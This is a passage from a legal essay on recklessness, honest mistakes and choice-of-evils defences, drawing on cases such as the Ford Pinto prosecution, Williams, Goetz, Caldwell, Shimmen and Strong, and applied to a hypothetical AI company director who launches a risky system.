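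The belief that mattered in *Ruan* was also narrower than a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. It concerned whether the doctor was authorised to write the prescriptions. A doctor may think that strong opioids do his patients more good than harm and still know that he has no authority to prescribe them as he does, because his prescriptions fall outside professional practice. The director might be in a similar position if a statute made it a crime knowingly to release a system without a licence. That charge could fail if she believed she had a licence, but not merely because she believed she deserved one.

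### The prosecution of Ford

When a company weighs lives against costs in writing, a jury may later read the figures. In August 1978, a van struck a Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car caught fire, and three teenage girls died. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, making it the first American carmaker to face that charge over the design of a car.

Ford already had a reputation for trading lives against money. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a company analysis that valued each death at $200,000, the average court award at the time. The analysis estimated that preventing the fires would cost $137.5 million, more than the benefits, and Ford did not move the fuel tank. In a civil case over another Pinto fire, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages,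 which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. The trial judge later cut the award to $3.5 million.

The usual story about this analysis is misleading. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford prepared it for the federal safety regulator, and that it concerned rollover fires in American vehicles generally, not rear-end collisions in Pintos. The figures fit his account, since $137.5 million at the quoted $11 a vehicle would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built.

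The Indiana jury acquitted Ford in March 1980, but the verdict does not show that the jurors approved of weighing lives against costs. The law Ford was charged under had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, so prosecutors had to prove that Ford recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during those weeks, not that it had designed the car recklessly years earlier. The judge also kept most of Ford's internal documents from the jury. Ford's lawyers argued that the van hit the Pinto so fast that other small cars would have burned too, and a juror could accept that argument without having any view on how to value a life.

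Jurors in later civil cases were more explicit. After a jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages against General Motors in *Moseley v. General Motors*, jurors told interviewers that the company must have known of the risk because it had analysed it. In 1999 another jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns suffered in a Chevrolet Malibu, and jurors told reporters that the company had valued life too lightly.

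### An experiment on corporate weighing

These trials involved different defects, victims and lawyers, so we cannot tell from the awards alone whether the analyses made jurors harsher. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with 489 adults eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident and decided whether to award punitive damages against the manufacturer, and how much to award. In some versions the company had analysed risks and costs before deciding against a safety improvement, and in others it had done no such analysis. Viscusi also varied the kind of analysis, including the value the company placed on a life.

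Viscusi thinks a sound analysis of risk and cost should help the company, because on his economic view a company is not even negligent if it leaves out a safety feature that costs more than it is worth. His participants instead awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. He found that they imposed greater sanctions even when the company had used the methods of government regulators.

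Regulators value lives by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the "value of a statistical life" is $9 million. Participants acting as jurors awarded more against a company when it placed a higher value on a life, even though a higher value justifies more spending on safety. Viscusi suggests that they started from the company's number and went above it to send a message. For example, a juror might award $2 million against a company that valued a life at $1 million, and $10 million against one that valued it at $7 million.

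Jurors who punish a company more for having analysed a danger may simply be applying the usual distinction between recklessness and negligence, because that company certainly knew of the danger, while one that did no analysis may not have known. The extra punishment would be for the weighing itself only if participants assumed that both companies knew equally well. Participants' larger awards against companies that placed a higher value on life are harder to defend, since those companies had shown at least as much concern for their customers.

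In a further experiment, Viscusi (2002) found that awards depended on how the trial presented the economic analysis. Mock jurors in another experiment would not or could not follow model instructions on punitive damages. If awards depend on presentation, the experiments do not establish that jurors object to every form of weighing risks against benefits.

### Reasonable and unreasonable false beliefs

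Viscusi's companies knew the risks and decided what to do about them, whereas Thompson and Pierce were mistaken about the facts. Other research has examined how people judge such mistakes. In *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe (2010) used stories such as one about a father who tells his small child to stay put beside a bath, then leaves, believing that the child will obey. People blame the father more if the child climbs in and drowns than if nothing happens. The usual explanation is that they react to the death.

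Young and her colleagues separated the outcome from the father's belief and found that blame depended more on whether the belief was false than on the outcome. Participants also considered false beliefs less justified, and they blamed people more for holding unjustified ones. This suggests that people are less lenient toward a sincere mistake when it also seems careless, which is closer to Holmes's approach than to that of the judges in *Thompson*. But participants may have judged a belief unjustified only because they had learned it was false. Jurors in a homicide trial always know that someone died, so they could likewise judge a defendant's belief unjustified even if it was well supported at the time.

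### What mock jurors cannot show

Viscusi had attributed his results partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubted this explanation. Showing hindsight bias requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not, and every participant in the car experiment knew about the accident. MacCoun also found no evidence in the experiment that people who read about a corporate analysis thought the accident more likely. Reid Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998) had made the necessary comparison with a story about a railway. It asked some people, who had not been told of any accident, whether it was reckless to keep running trains over a stretch of track.

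MacCoun was willing to assume that the extra punishment was real, but argued that simulations can demonstrate a bias without showing how large it would be in an actual trial. Viscusi's participants decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. Trials also include cross-examination, competing experts and a defendant whom the jurors can watch for days. Being able to watch the defendant is especially important when the defence is sincerity, because jurors have to decide whether his belief was honest, while participants in an experiment can be told that it was.

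Replacing jurors with judges might not solve the problem either. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens did. MacCoun cites at least two studies that found hindsight bias in judges, and the legal scholar Richard Lempert's argument that Hastie and Viscusi's data show roughly equal bias in both groups. Hastie and Viscusi published a reply to Lempert, so the comparison remains disputed.

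Punitive damages are also an imperfect measure of how reckless people think a defendant was. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, found that jury-eligible people largely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely he deserved punishment, but named erratic sums. Criminal jurors decide whether the prosecution has proved each element of the offence rather than naming a sum, so an anchoring effect on dollar amounts is little evidence of how they would decide.

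### Whether lay reactions should set the standard

If recklessness depends partly on the values of the community, ordinary people's anger at a company's calculation is at least relevant. MacCoun suggests that Viscusi's results may reflect a clash between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice, not only a mistake in reasoning. One juror in the Malibu case complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. The juror may have understood the arithmetic and objected to the company weighing other people's lives against its own costs.

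Anger that a company made a calculation at all is a poor guide to whether the risk was reasonable, though. Suppose two companies sell identical cars with the same known defect, and only one compares the cost of repair with the expected deaths. Their customers face the same danger, and the company that made no comparison has taken no more care to protect them. If jurors punish only the company that did, cautious lawyers will advise companies to stop making such calculations.

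Viscusi thinks something like this happened at General Motors. The company told employees not to use words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in their reports. It estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost about $100 million but, as far as he could find, didn't estimate how many lives the recall would save. It later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. At $9.2 million a life, preventing them would have been worth about $1.14 billion. Viscusi is conjecturing that punitive awards led to the company's silence, but the incentive to avoid writing down risks is clear. The director would face the same incentive if jurors treated her written estimate of 2% as the offence itself, instead of as evidence of what she knew.

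His remedy goes too far in the other direction. He proposes that a company should not count as negligent for leaving out a safety feature that fails a proper cost-benefit test, and that plaintiffs should not be allowed to show the jury the analysis. That would replace jurors' value judgement with an economic formula. The formula is also based on the risks people accept for themselves, such as a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death that a worker might take for an extra $900 a year. This is a reasonable way to price a risk to a customer who knows about it and could pay for a safer car, but a much weaker basis for deciding how much danger someone may impose on people who were offered neither compensation nor a chance to refuse.

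## Honest mistakes about facts that would justify the risk

A jury may not accept that the director's hoped-for cures justify endangering people who never agreed to the risk. Her lawyers might do better to argue that she made a mistake of fact. They would say she honestly believed that a rival would otherwise build something more dangerous, and that if she had been right, going ahead would have made everyone safer. This argument relies on a justifying circumstance, a fact that would make an otherwise wrongful act permissible if it were true. The usual example is being under attack, and English criminal law is very lenient towards people who honestly but wrongly think they are.

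### An honest belief need not be reasonable

Gladstone Williams was riding the bus home from work when, by his account, he saw a man named Mason dragging a youth along and hitting him repeatedly. Williams got off and asked what was going on. Mason said, truthfully, that he was arresting the youth for mugging a woman, but he also falsely claimed to be a police officer and could not produce a warrant card. In the struggle that followed, Williams punched him, and Mason ended up with loosened teeth and bleeding gums. The trial judge told the jurors that Williams's mistake could excuse him only if he had reasonable grounds for it, and they convicted him of assault.

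Lane (1983), in *R v Williams (Gladstone)*, rejected that direction for the Court of Appeal. The jury should have asked whether Williams would have been guilty of anything if the facts had been as he believed. If not, he was entitled to an acquittal, however unreasonable his mistake. Jurors might doubt that he had really made an unreasonable mistake, but the prosecution had to prove that he had not.

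The rule came from *DPP v Morgan* (1975). Three men accused of rape said they had believed the woman was consenting, because her husband had told them any resistance would be a pretence. The House of Lords held that an honest belief in consent was a defence even without reasonable grounds, but it let the convictions stand because it thought no reasonable jury would have believed the men. Duff criticises the decision, but he sets out the subjectivist view that a man who firmly believes a woman consents is not aware of any risk that she doesn't, so he cannot be reckless about it. Parliament has since reversed the rule for sexual offences but not for self-defence.

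*Morgan* is harder to apply to self-defence because lack of consent is part of the definition of rape. A man who believes the woman consents does not intend what the law forbids, but someone who shoots a person he wrongly believes is attacking him still intends to shoot that person. In *Beckford v The Queen*, an appeal from Jamaica against a murder conviction, Griffiths (1987) addressed this by describing the necessary intent as one "to act unlawfully", which a person lacks if he believes in facts that would justify self-defence.

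Taken literally, the same reasoning would excuse a man who knew all the facts and sincerely thought the law allowed him to shoot trespassers, because he does not intend to act unlawfully either. Griffiths avoided that result by limiting the rule to beliefs in *facts* that, if true, would justify the force.

### The jury still judges the response

Parliament put the rule into section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*. *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (Lloyd-Jones and Stephens, 2023) divides the jury's task under it into two parts. Jurors decide what the defendant genuinely believed was happening (the trigger), and they decide by their own standard whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances he believed in (the response).

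A woman crossing a dark car park might hear someone running up behind her and hit him with her umbrella, when he was in fact returning her purse. If she honestly thought he was about to grab her, the jury judges her response as if he had been, and would probably find a blow with an umbrella reasonable. If she had stabbed him in the neck, the jury would make the same assumption but would probably convict her. Her belief that stabbing was a reasonable response to being grabbed would not be a defence.

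The defendant's honest belief also has some bearing on whether her response was reasonable. Under section 76, jurors are to bear in mind that a person in danger may be unable "to weigh to a nicety" how much force is necessary. If she did only what she honestly and instinctively thought necessary, that is strong evidence that she acted reasonably. Householders have more latitude, because the force they use against an intruder can be disproportionate, though not grossly so, and still count as reasonable. But defendants cannot rely on even an honest mistake if they made it because they had chosen to get drunk.

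The director could not rely on section 76. It covers self-defence, the defence of property, the prevention of crime and lawful arrest, and the people her system killed were not attacking anyone. If a court applied the same test by analogy, it would accept the facts about the rival as she honestly believed them to be, and the jury would decide whether launching was a reasonable response to those facts.

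### Courts that also require reasonable grounds

In December 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a New York subway train after one of them asked him for five dollars. He told police he was certain none of them had a gun, but that he had feared being "maimed". A mugger had injured him a few years before. After firing four shots he saw that one of the four seemed unhurt, said "here's another", and fired the bullet that severed the young man's spinal cord.

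New York allows deadly force only if the defendant "reasonably believes" it necessary. In *People v Goetz*, the lower courts took this to mean that the belief must have been reasonable to the defendant himself. They dismissed the most serious charges because the prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider how a reasonable man would have acted. Wachtler (1986) reinstated the charges. On the lower courts' reading, jurors who believed that Goetz felt justified would have had to acquit him, whatever anyone else would have thought in his place. Wachtler traced the requirement of reasonable grounds to an 1829 statute. The belief had never needed to be correct, but an earlier decision had held that "mere fear or fancy" was not enough.

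A jury later acquitted Goetz of everything except a weapons offence, so an objective test does not guarantee a conviction. The English test might not have helped him much, because a jury that accepted his fear of being maimed would still have had to decide whether the last shot, at a man sitting on a bench, was a proportionate response.

English law once required reasonable grounds in police disciplinary cases. In December 2015 armed police surrounded a stolen car near a London court after learning of a plot to free a prisoner at gunpoint. An officer known as W80 opened the passenger door and shot Jermaine Baker dead, believing that Baker was reaching for a gun. Baker had no gun in his bag, but there was an imitation gun in the back of the car. Prosecutors brought no charges. Police watchdogs accepted that W80's belief was honest but thought it unreasonable. The path of the bullet suggested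 that Baker had raised his hand with the palm towards the windscreen, and W80 had fired almost as soon as the door was open.

Lloyd-Jones and Stephens, with the other three justices agreeing, held that a disciplinary panel could find misconduct on that basis. The regulations required force to be "necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances". In 2008, ministers had dropped the word "knowingly" from an earlier version. Police discipline was also meant to help officers learn from mistakes, which is difficult if a panel cannot consider whether a mistake was reasonable.

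That ruling no longer applies to new cases. The government commissioned a review after a jury acquitted the officer who shot Chris Kaba. Godwin and Fulford (2025), in *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*, argued for a return to honest belief. They thought the police could learn from a shooting without a misconduct finding, and noted that the College of Policing had revised its guidance on armed policing after a public inquiry found Baker's killing lawful. They also thought the ruling was discouraging officers from taking armed roles. Police chiefs told them that the number of armed officers had fallen by 583, or 8.8%, since April 2019. That decline began four years before the Supreme Court ruled, and Godwin and Fulford acknowledged it had several causes.

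Under the new standard, which took effect on 30 June 2026, officers use force only "when they honestly believe this to be necessary", and the force must still be proportionate and reasonable (quoted in the law firm Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*). Opponents had warned that this would weaken accountability, for example in a House of Lords speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Older cases formally remain under the W80 test, but the IOPC expects forces to withdraw proceedings that depend on it unless circumstances are exceptional (*Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour*, 2026).

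### The choice of evils in the Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code takes a middle position. Section 3.02 gives a defence to people who cause harm to prevent greater harm. The director could try to use it, because it does not require that the person she harmed was attacking anyone.

Suppose an engineer thinks a dam is about to burst and drown a village. She opens a gate to lower the water, knowing the flood will kill a camper downstream. Her gauge was faulty, and the dam was never in danger.

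The engineer had to believe that opening the gate was "necessary to avoid an evil", a phrase the encyclopedia entry *Justification* quotes from the Code. She did believe this, and at this stage it does not matter that she was wrong.

The harm she was trying to avoid must also be greater than the harm that the law of homicide exists to prevent. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury makes this comparison, not the defendant. The *Maine Revised Statutes* make this explicit by requiring the harm avoided to be greater "according to ordinary standards of reasonableness". The lives of hundreds of villagers outweigh the life of one camper, so the engineer meets this requirement. She would not have met it if she had opened the gate to protect the power company's turbines, even if she sincerely valued them above the camper.

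The defence is also unavailable if the legislature has already settled the question. For example, if a state had banned the launch of any AI system with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, the director probably could not argue that launching one with a 2% risk was the lesser evil.

Finally, under section 3.02(2), the engineer can lose the defence because of how she came to believe in the danger. If she was reckless in judging that she had to open the gate, she cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. If she was negligent, she cannot use it against a charge that requires only negligence. The result depends on what she did about the gauge:

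| How she formed her belief | Murder | Manslaughter (recklessness) | Negligent homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any careful engineer would have trusted the gauge | Defence | Defence | Defence |
| A careful engineer would have checked a second gauge, but she didn't think of it | Defence | Defence | No defence |
| She knew the gauge was probably faulty and had time to check it, but didn't | Defence | No defence | No defence |

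Section 3.09(2) applies the same scheme to self-defence and other uses of force. In a state that follows the Code, Williams could therefore have been guilty of recklessly injuring Mason if he had realized that he might be misreading the scene. New York's drafters used the Code as a guide but kept the requirement of a reasonable belief, so even a merely careless mistake about an attack can leave a defendant there guilty of the most serious charge.

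The scheme fits the rest of the *Model Penal Code*, which defines the "material elements" of an offence broadly enough to cover matters connected with whether a justification exists. Someone who is careless about whether she needs to flood a valley is therefore in much the same position as someone who is careless about whether anyone is camping there.

### Whether the rival is a fact

"If I don't build it, someone worse will" consists mostly of predictions about what the rival will do and how dangerous its system would be. Under both the subjectivist view and section 3.02, a court would start by accepting all of the director's predictions if she honestly believed them.

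She need not be certain what the rival will do. Let *r* be the chance that the rival builds if she stops, and *s* the chance that it builds if she goes ahead. If she stops, the risk of catastrophe is 0.05*r*. If she goes ahead, everyone is safe only if her system and any rival system are both harmless. Assuming the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.05*s*), or 0.02 + 0.049*s*.

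| What the rival does | Risk if she stops | Risk if she goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Builds only if she stops | 5% | 2% |
| Builds if she stops, and has an even chance of building if she doesn't | 5% | 4.5% |
| Builds whatever she does | 5% | 6.9% |
| Builds only to keep up with her | 0% | 6.9% |

With these figures, going ahead makes the world safer only if it lowers the rival's chance of building by about 40 percentage points. Her launch would have to cut that chance to about 61% if the rival were certain to build if she held back, or to about 41% if the chance were 80%.

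The combined risk of 6.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) would be lower if the two systems shared a flaw that made their dangers overlap, but it could not fall below the rival's own 5%. If the rival is going to build regardless, the director's launch can reduce the total danger only if it makes the rival's system safer, perhaps because the rival copies her safeguards. The launch would have to cut the rival's risk from 5% to about 3% just to offset the 2% she adds.

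The rival's chief executive can make the same argument about the director. If each laboratory thinks the other is the dangerous one and builds to displace it, neither displaces the other. The director should know this, and it is a reason to doubt that her launch will make the rival give up.

A jury would also need to know how confident she was. In *Beyond Belief*, Johnson discusses a man named Wilson who pointed a gun at a friend and pulled the trigger as a joke, believing the gun was unloaded. Johnson values the joke at +1 and the friend's death at −100. If Wilson was 90% sure the gun was empty, he believed it in the ordinary sense, but the expected value of pulling the trigger was (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −100), or −9.1. He would have needed to be about 99% sure before the risk was reasonable.

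The director may likewise believe that the rival will give up while knowing that it could easily carry on. If she is only 30% sure that it will give up, then by her own figures the risk of launching is about 5.4%, compared with at most 5% if she stops, so she could not honestly say that launching was safer.

Even if all her predictions were correct, she would also be relying on the moral premise that a person may impose a danger on others because somebody else would have imposed a worse one. A waste contractor dumps ten barrels of solvent in a river because the only other bidder would have dumped twenty-five. The villagers downstream are better off than they would have been, and some of them may thank him. Others may say that he poisoned their water and that what the other bidder would have done doesn't excuse him. The villagers agree about the number of barrels but disagree about whether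 it justifies what he did. A murderer has no defence merely because another killer was ready to kill the same victim, although section 3.02 does let a jury consider whether the defendant prevented a greater evil.

If the rival shut down, the director's response would make it clearer which part she is relying on. Stopping too would mean the rival was her reason, but if she carried on, she must think the benefits are worth a 2% risk whatever anyone else does, and the jury would again have to judge her values.

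She would face other difficulties under section 3.02. Launching must be necessary, and she might have been able to warn the government or negotiate a joint pause instead. If she started the race by announcing her system early, and should have foreseen that the rival would respond, she may have been at fault in bringing about the choice of evils and could lose the defence for that reason too. Some states are stricter. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* requires an "imminent" harm, as does Maine's statute, and it would be hard to describe a rival two years from finishing as an imminent harm.

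### Whether an unreasonable belief should be enough

The main argument for the English rule is that people generally should not be punished for crimes they did not intend or for the consequences of honest mistakes. Lord Scott said this in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), in a passage that Lloyd-Jones and Stephens quote. Williams meant to rescue a boy from a beating, and convicting him of the same offence as a man who punches strangers for fun would treat an honest mistake as malice.

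Defenders also doubt that the rule lets many liars go free. Jurors seldom believe a defendant who claims to have made a mistake that no sensible person would make, and Griffiths said that English experience had not borne out the fear of too many spurious claims.

The case against excusing an honest but unreasonable mistake concerns the person who gets hurt. Lord Scott thought it would be unacceptable for one man's unreasonable mistake to set aside another's right not to be attacked, so he required reasonable grounds when a victim sues for damages. This is compatible with his answer for criminal cases, where an honest belief is enough, because a court can decline to imprison a man and still make him compensate the person he harmed. By the same reasoning, an honest but careless director might avoid prison and still owe compensation to the victims' families.

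A rule of honest belief also gives people little incentive to check their beliefs. That matters less in an emergency, when there is no time to check, and most arguments for leniency concern emergencies. Williams had moments to decide, and W80 had less. The director has months, in which she can commission forecasts of what the rival will do, ask its staff, or pay someone to argue the other side. If she does none of this, it is harder to see why everyone else should bear the consequences.

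The safeguard Griffiths relied on is also weaker in her case. Jurors know roughly what an attack looks like, so they can tell when a claim to have seen one is absurd. Few of them know how a rival laboratory behaves when a competitor launches first, so they would find it much harder to conclude that a belief about this was too unreasonable to be honest.

The Model Penal Code's scheme fits the director's case better than either the English rule or New York's. If she honestly believed that the rival would build anyway but carelessly failed to investigate, her belief would give her a defence to manslaughter but not to negligent homicide. If she only suspected it and preferred not to find out, she could lose the defence to manslaughter as well.

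## Believing that precautions have removed the risk

The director's belief about her rival would at best justify a danger she admits creating. A defendant who thinks her precautions have removed the danger altogether can have a stronger defence, because she does not believe she is taking any risk and so sees nothing to justify. For two decades, English courts debated how to treat such defendants, because the definition of recklessness they then used seemed not to cover them.

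### The gap in *Caldwell*

Caldwell had a grievance against the owner of a hotel where he had been working. One night he got very drunk and set fire to the hotel while about ten guests were staying there. The fire did little damage, and at his trial he said it had never crossed his mind that anyone might be in danger. Lord Diplock gave the leading judgment in the House of Lords in 1981. As Duff sets out Diplock's definition, a person is reckless if he does something that creates an obvious risk of harm and either has given no thought to whether there is such a risk or has recognised that there is some risk and gone ahead anyway.

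Suppose three plumbers each solder a pipe beside a dry wooden beam, and each sets a house on fire. The first never thought about fire. The second realised that the beam might catch but wanted to finish quickly. The third splashed some water on the beam and concluded that it could not catch, although any careful plumber would have seen that he had used too little water. Under Lord Diplock's definition, a person is reckless if he gives no thought to an obvious risk or recognises a risk and takes it. The third plumber did neither, so he was not reckless. Lawyers call this gap the recklessness lacuna.

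The gap may not have been a mistake. Duff points out that if Lord Diplock had meant to include the third plumber, he could have stopped after saying that the risk must be obvious. Davies, in *Recklessness Re-examined*, quotes a similar argument by the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith. Lord Diplock insisted that recklessness was a state of mind, but if every state of mind counted as reckless, a jury would have no reason to ask about the defendant's.

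Whether or not the gap was deliberate, it conflicted with the reason for the new definition. Lord Diplock had wanted to spare jurors from deciding whether a defendant had failed to notice a risk or had noticed it and taken it anyway. *Recklessness* (Crosby, 2008) reports the legal scholar Glanville Williams's reply that jurors would now have to decide whether a defendant had failed to notice a risk or had ruled it out, which is at least as fine a distinction.

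Davies adds that a defendant can use the gap only for the danger he actually considered. In Davies's example, someone shipping animals by sea worries that they will infect one another, has them all vaccinated, and leaves them loose on deck, where the waves wash them overboard. The shipper ruled out disease but gave no thought to drowning, so under *Caldwell* he is reckless about the deaths. If the director had carefully ruled out the theft of her system but never considered that it might cause a catastrophe while running normally, her work on theft would not help her either.

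### Missing a window by two inches

Shimmen held a green belt and a yellow belt in a Korean martial art. He was fooling around with friends outside a shop after an evening of drinking when one of them warned that he might hurt somebody one day. To show that he was in control, he aimed a kick at the shop window, meaning to stop just short of the glass, and broke it. Prosecutors charged him with criminal damage. He said he had thought about the danger and had "eliminated as much risk as possible" by aiming to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres. The magistrates accepted that this put him outside Lord Diplock's definition of recklessness and acquitted him.

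The Divisional Court reversed the acquittal. Mr Justice Taylor accepted that a person who considers whether there is a risk and wrongly concludes that there is none might fall into the gap. But he thought a person who takes precautions is different, because he must have recognised a risk in order to guard against it. If the precautions fail, he has recognised "some risk" and gone on to act, even if he expected them to work.

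Duff calls this argument untenable. The definition requires that the defendant recognised that his act was risky and then did that same act. Shimmen recognised the danger of a kick aimed to miss by two millimetres, but he aimed his kick to miss by two inches, which was a different act. The relevant question is how risky he thought the kick he actually attempted was. Davies makes the same objection by distinguishing residual risk, the risk a person believes remains after his precautions, from what he calls "abstract risk", the risk there would have been without them.

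If knowing about the abstract risk were enough, the third plumber would be reckless because wetting the beam showed that he knew of it, while a fourth plumber who glanced at the beam and decided that such wood never burns would not be. The law would then favour the person who saw no need for care over the one who tried to be careful. According to Crosby, the legal scholar Diane Birch objected to *Shimmen* on this ground, saying that the person "trying his incompetent best may be the worthier soul".

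Duff would still have convicted Shimmen, for the simpler reason that a man who has eliminated as much risk as possible believes that some is left. Shimmen might have avoided conviction if the remaining risk was negligible and reasonable to take, but Duff thinks it is unreasonable to take even a slight risk with somebody else's window just to show off. On this view, Shimmen was reckless even under the older test of awareness. Davies thinks this also best explains the court's decision, since Taylor noted that Shimmen had not concluded that there was no risk.

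Glanville Williams, in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, was less sure of what Shimmen had believed. He noticed that the court sometimes spoke of eliminating the risk and sometimes of minimising it, apparently without seeing that the difference mattered. He thought the court could have sent the case back for the magistrates to decide which of these Shimmen believed he had done. He also suggested that a prosecutor might find out by asking whether Shimmen would have kicked with the same force towards his girlfriend's or his baby's head, relying on his ability to stop an inch away. If the answer was no, Shimmen knew that his foot might travel further than he intended.

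The question is a good way to expose someone who says "no risk" but means "not much", but it shows less about how much risk he thought there was. A careful man might refuse to kick towards a baby's head at odds of a million to one, though at those odds the expected damage to a £500 window is a twentieth of a penny. His refusal shows that he thinks there is some risk, but not that he thinks it is large enough to matter for a window. Davies defends the test's strictness because it resolves doubt in favour of the victim, but criminal trials normally give the defendant the benefit of any doubt about what he believed.

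### Precautions that come too late

A precaution that works perfectly may still not defeat a charge of recklessness if there was danger before it took effect. David Merrick had fallen out with a cable television company in Nottingham and offered to remove its old equipment from people's homes. In April 1992 he took a signal booster out of a woman's front garden with her written consent. He knew this would expose a live mains cable, and had brought cement and other materials to bury it safely. He estimated the cable was exposed for about six minutes.

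Prosecutors charged Merrick with damaging property while reckless about endangering life. He said he had never thought there was any risk, because he was competent to do the work. But under cross-examination he accepted that exposing the cable had created a risk, which he had then dealt with. The trial judge ruled that precautions could provide a defence only if Merrick had taken them before he did the damage. Merrick changed his plea to guilty and then appealed.

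In *Regina v David Stephen Merrick* (1995), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It distinguished between preventing a risk and remedying one that already exists, and held that only prevention could take a defendant outside Lord Diplock's definition. By the time Merrick buried the cable, he had already endangered anyone who might have touched it.

The distinction is sound as far as it goes, since a child could have reached the cable in six minutes. Merrick's admission also mattered a great deal. If he had stood beside the cable throughout, certain that nobody could get past him, he would still have buried it too late, but he could have said that he had prevented any danger from arising by standing guard. A court following the Court of Appeal would then have to decide whether he believed that.

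The director would be in Merrick's position if she released her system a week before switching on its safeguards. She might be right that the safeguards reduce the risk to 2%, but for that week she would knowingly have run the risk the system posed without them.

### Whether there was a gap at all

The House of Lords returned to the subject in *Regina v Reid* (1992), an appeal by a man convicted of causing death by reckless driving. It kept Lord Diplock's approach, which he had extended to driving in *R v Lawrence* on the same day as *Caldwell*. Lord Goff thought words like "loophole" and "lacuna" were misleading. The law distinguished reckless driving from dangerous driving, and he saw nothing surprising in a driver being dangerous without being reckless. He gave the example of someone who drives at a normal speed the wrong way down a one-way street, believing in good faith that traffic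 runs both ways.

He doubted that many defendants could benefit. In practice, a driver's claim that he had thought there was no risk would carry weight only if he could point to a specific mistaken belief that, if true, would have excluded the danger. The driver in the one-way street can do this, but a driver who overtakes on a blind bend because he trusts his reflexes cannot, since he has made no mistake about the road. Lord Keith similarly spoke of an "understandable and excusable mistake".

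Lord Goff was describing how juries weigh evidence in driving cases, so his remark is not a general rule that faith in one's own skill never counts. But it helps distinguish two ways the director might have come to believe that her safeguards had removed the danger. If an outside tester had sent her a falsified report that the system could not operate without human approval, she could point to that report, just as the driver can point to the missing sign. If she had relied only on her confidence in her engineers, she would have no comparable evidence, and jurors would have less reason to believe that she saw no risk.

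Crosby found that no defendant had successfully relied on the gap. Shimmen won before the magistrates but lost on appeal, and Merrick lost at every stage.

### After *R v G*

The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in 2003 and made awareness of the risk essential again. A plumber who ruled out a fire is still not reckless, but this is no longer an exception, because a plumber who never thought about the risk is not reckless either.

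| State of mind | *Caldwell* | *R v G* |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no thought to an obvious risk | Reckless | Not reckless |
| Considered an obvious risk and concluded there was none | Not reckless | Not reckless |
| Recognised an obvious risk and unreasonably ran it | Reckless | Reckless |
| Recognised a risk that only an expert would see, and unreasonably ran it | Not reckless, on J. C. Smith's reading | Reckless |

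The last row matters for the director. Smith noticed that because Lord Diplock required an "obvious" risk, an expert who knew about a danger that an ordinary sensible person would miss might escape liability. Other scholars read the definition differently, including one Crosby mentions who thinks the risk had to be obvious only when the defendant had given it no thought. The question no longer arises in England. If the director's test results showed her a danger that nobody outside her laboratory could have recognised, she was aware of it and so meets the first part of the test.

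A sincere belief that there is no risk therefore defeats a charge of recklessness in England even if the belief is foolish. The person who holds it may still be negligent, but negligence is enough to convict for only some offences. There is no offence of negligent criminal damage, so the third plumber would be acquitted, although the owner of the house could sue him. If somebody died in the fire, prosecutors could charge him with gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require proof that he foresaw the danger.

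Birch thought that excusing such people assumes, sometimes wrongly, that they would have behaved differently if they had known better. Perhaps the third plumber would have gone on soldering even if somebody had told him the beam was still dry enough to burn. Criminal courts don't normally ask this, because the law punishes people for what they did with the beliefs they had. But a moral critic can ask it, and a plumber who would have carried on anyway escapes conviction because of a mistake that didn't affect what he did.

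### A stabbing that the defendant thought was harmless

The principle that an honest belief in zero risk defeats recklessness is harder to accept when the belief is very wrong. The New York Court of Appeals had to apply it to such a belief in *People v. Strong* (1975). Robert Strong led a religious group in Rochester, New York, and taught that a master of "mind over matter" could stop a follower's heartbeat and breathing and plunge knives into the follower's chest without hurting him. He said he had done this countless times over 40 years and had never injured anyone. In January 1972 he performed the ceremony on a recent recruit, Kenneth Goings, using a hatchet and three knives, and Goings died.

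The jury convicted Strong of second-degree manslaughter, which in New York requires recklessness. His lawyers had asked the trial judge to let the jury consider the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge had refused. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial by six votes to one, because jurors could find that Strong believed in his powers even if they did not. If he did, and perceived no risk to Goings, he was negligent and not reckless.

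The court required "objective indications" that supported a defendant's account, so that defendants could not get the lesser charge just by saying they had seen no danger. In Strong's case, a follower had testified that Strong had performed the ceremony before without injury, and there was evidence that Goings had volunteered and had seen no danger in it.

Judge Gabrielli, dissenting, thought Strong had seen the risk and believed himself powerful enough to ignore it. He compared Strong to an archer who kills someone while trying to shoot an apple off their head. Being confident in his aim would not make the archer merely negligent.

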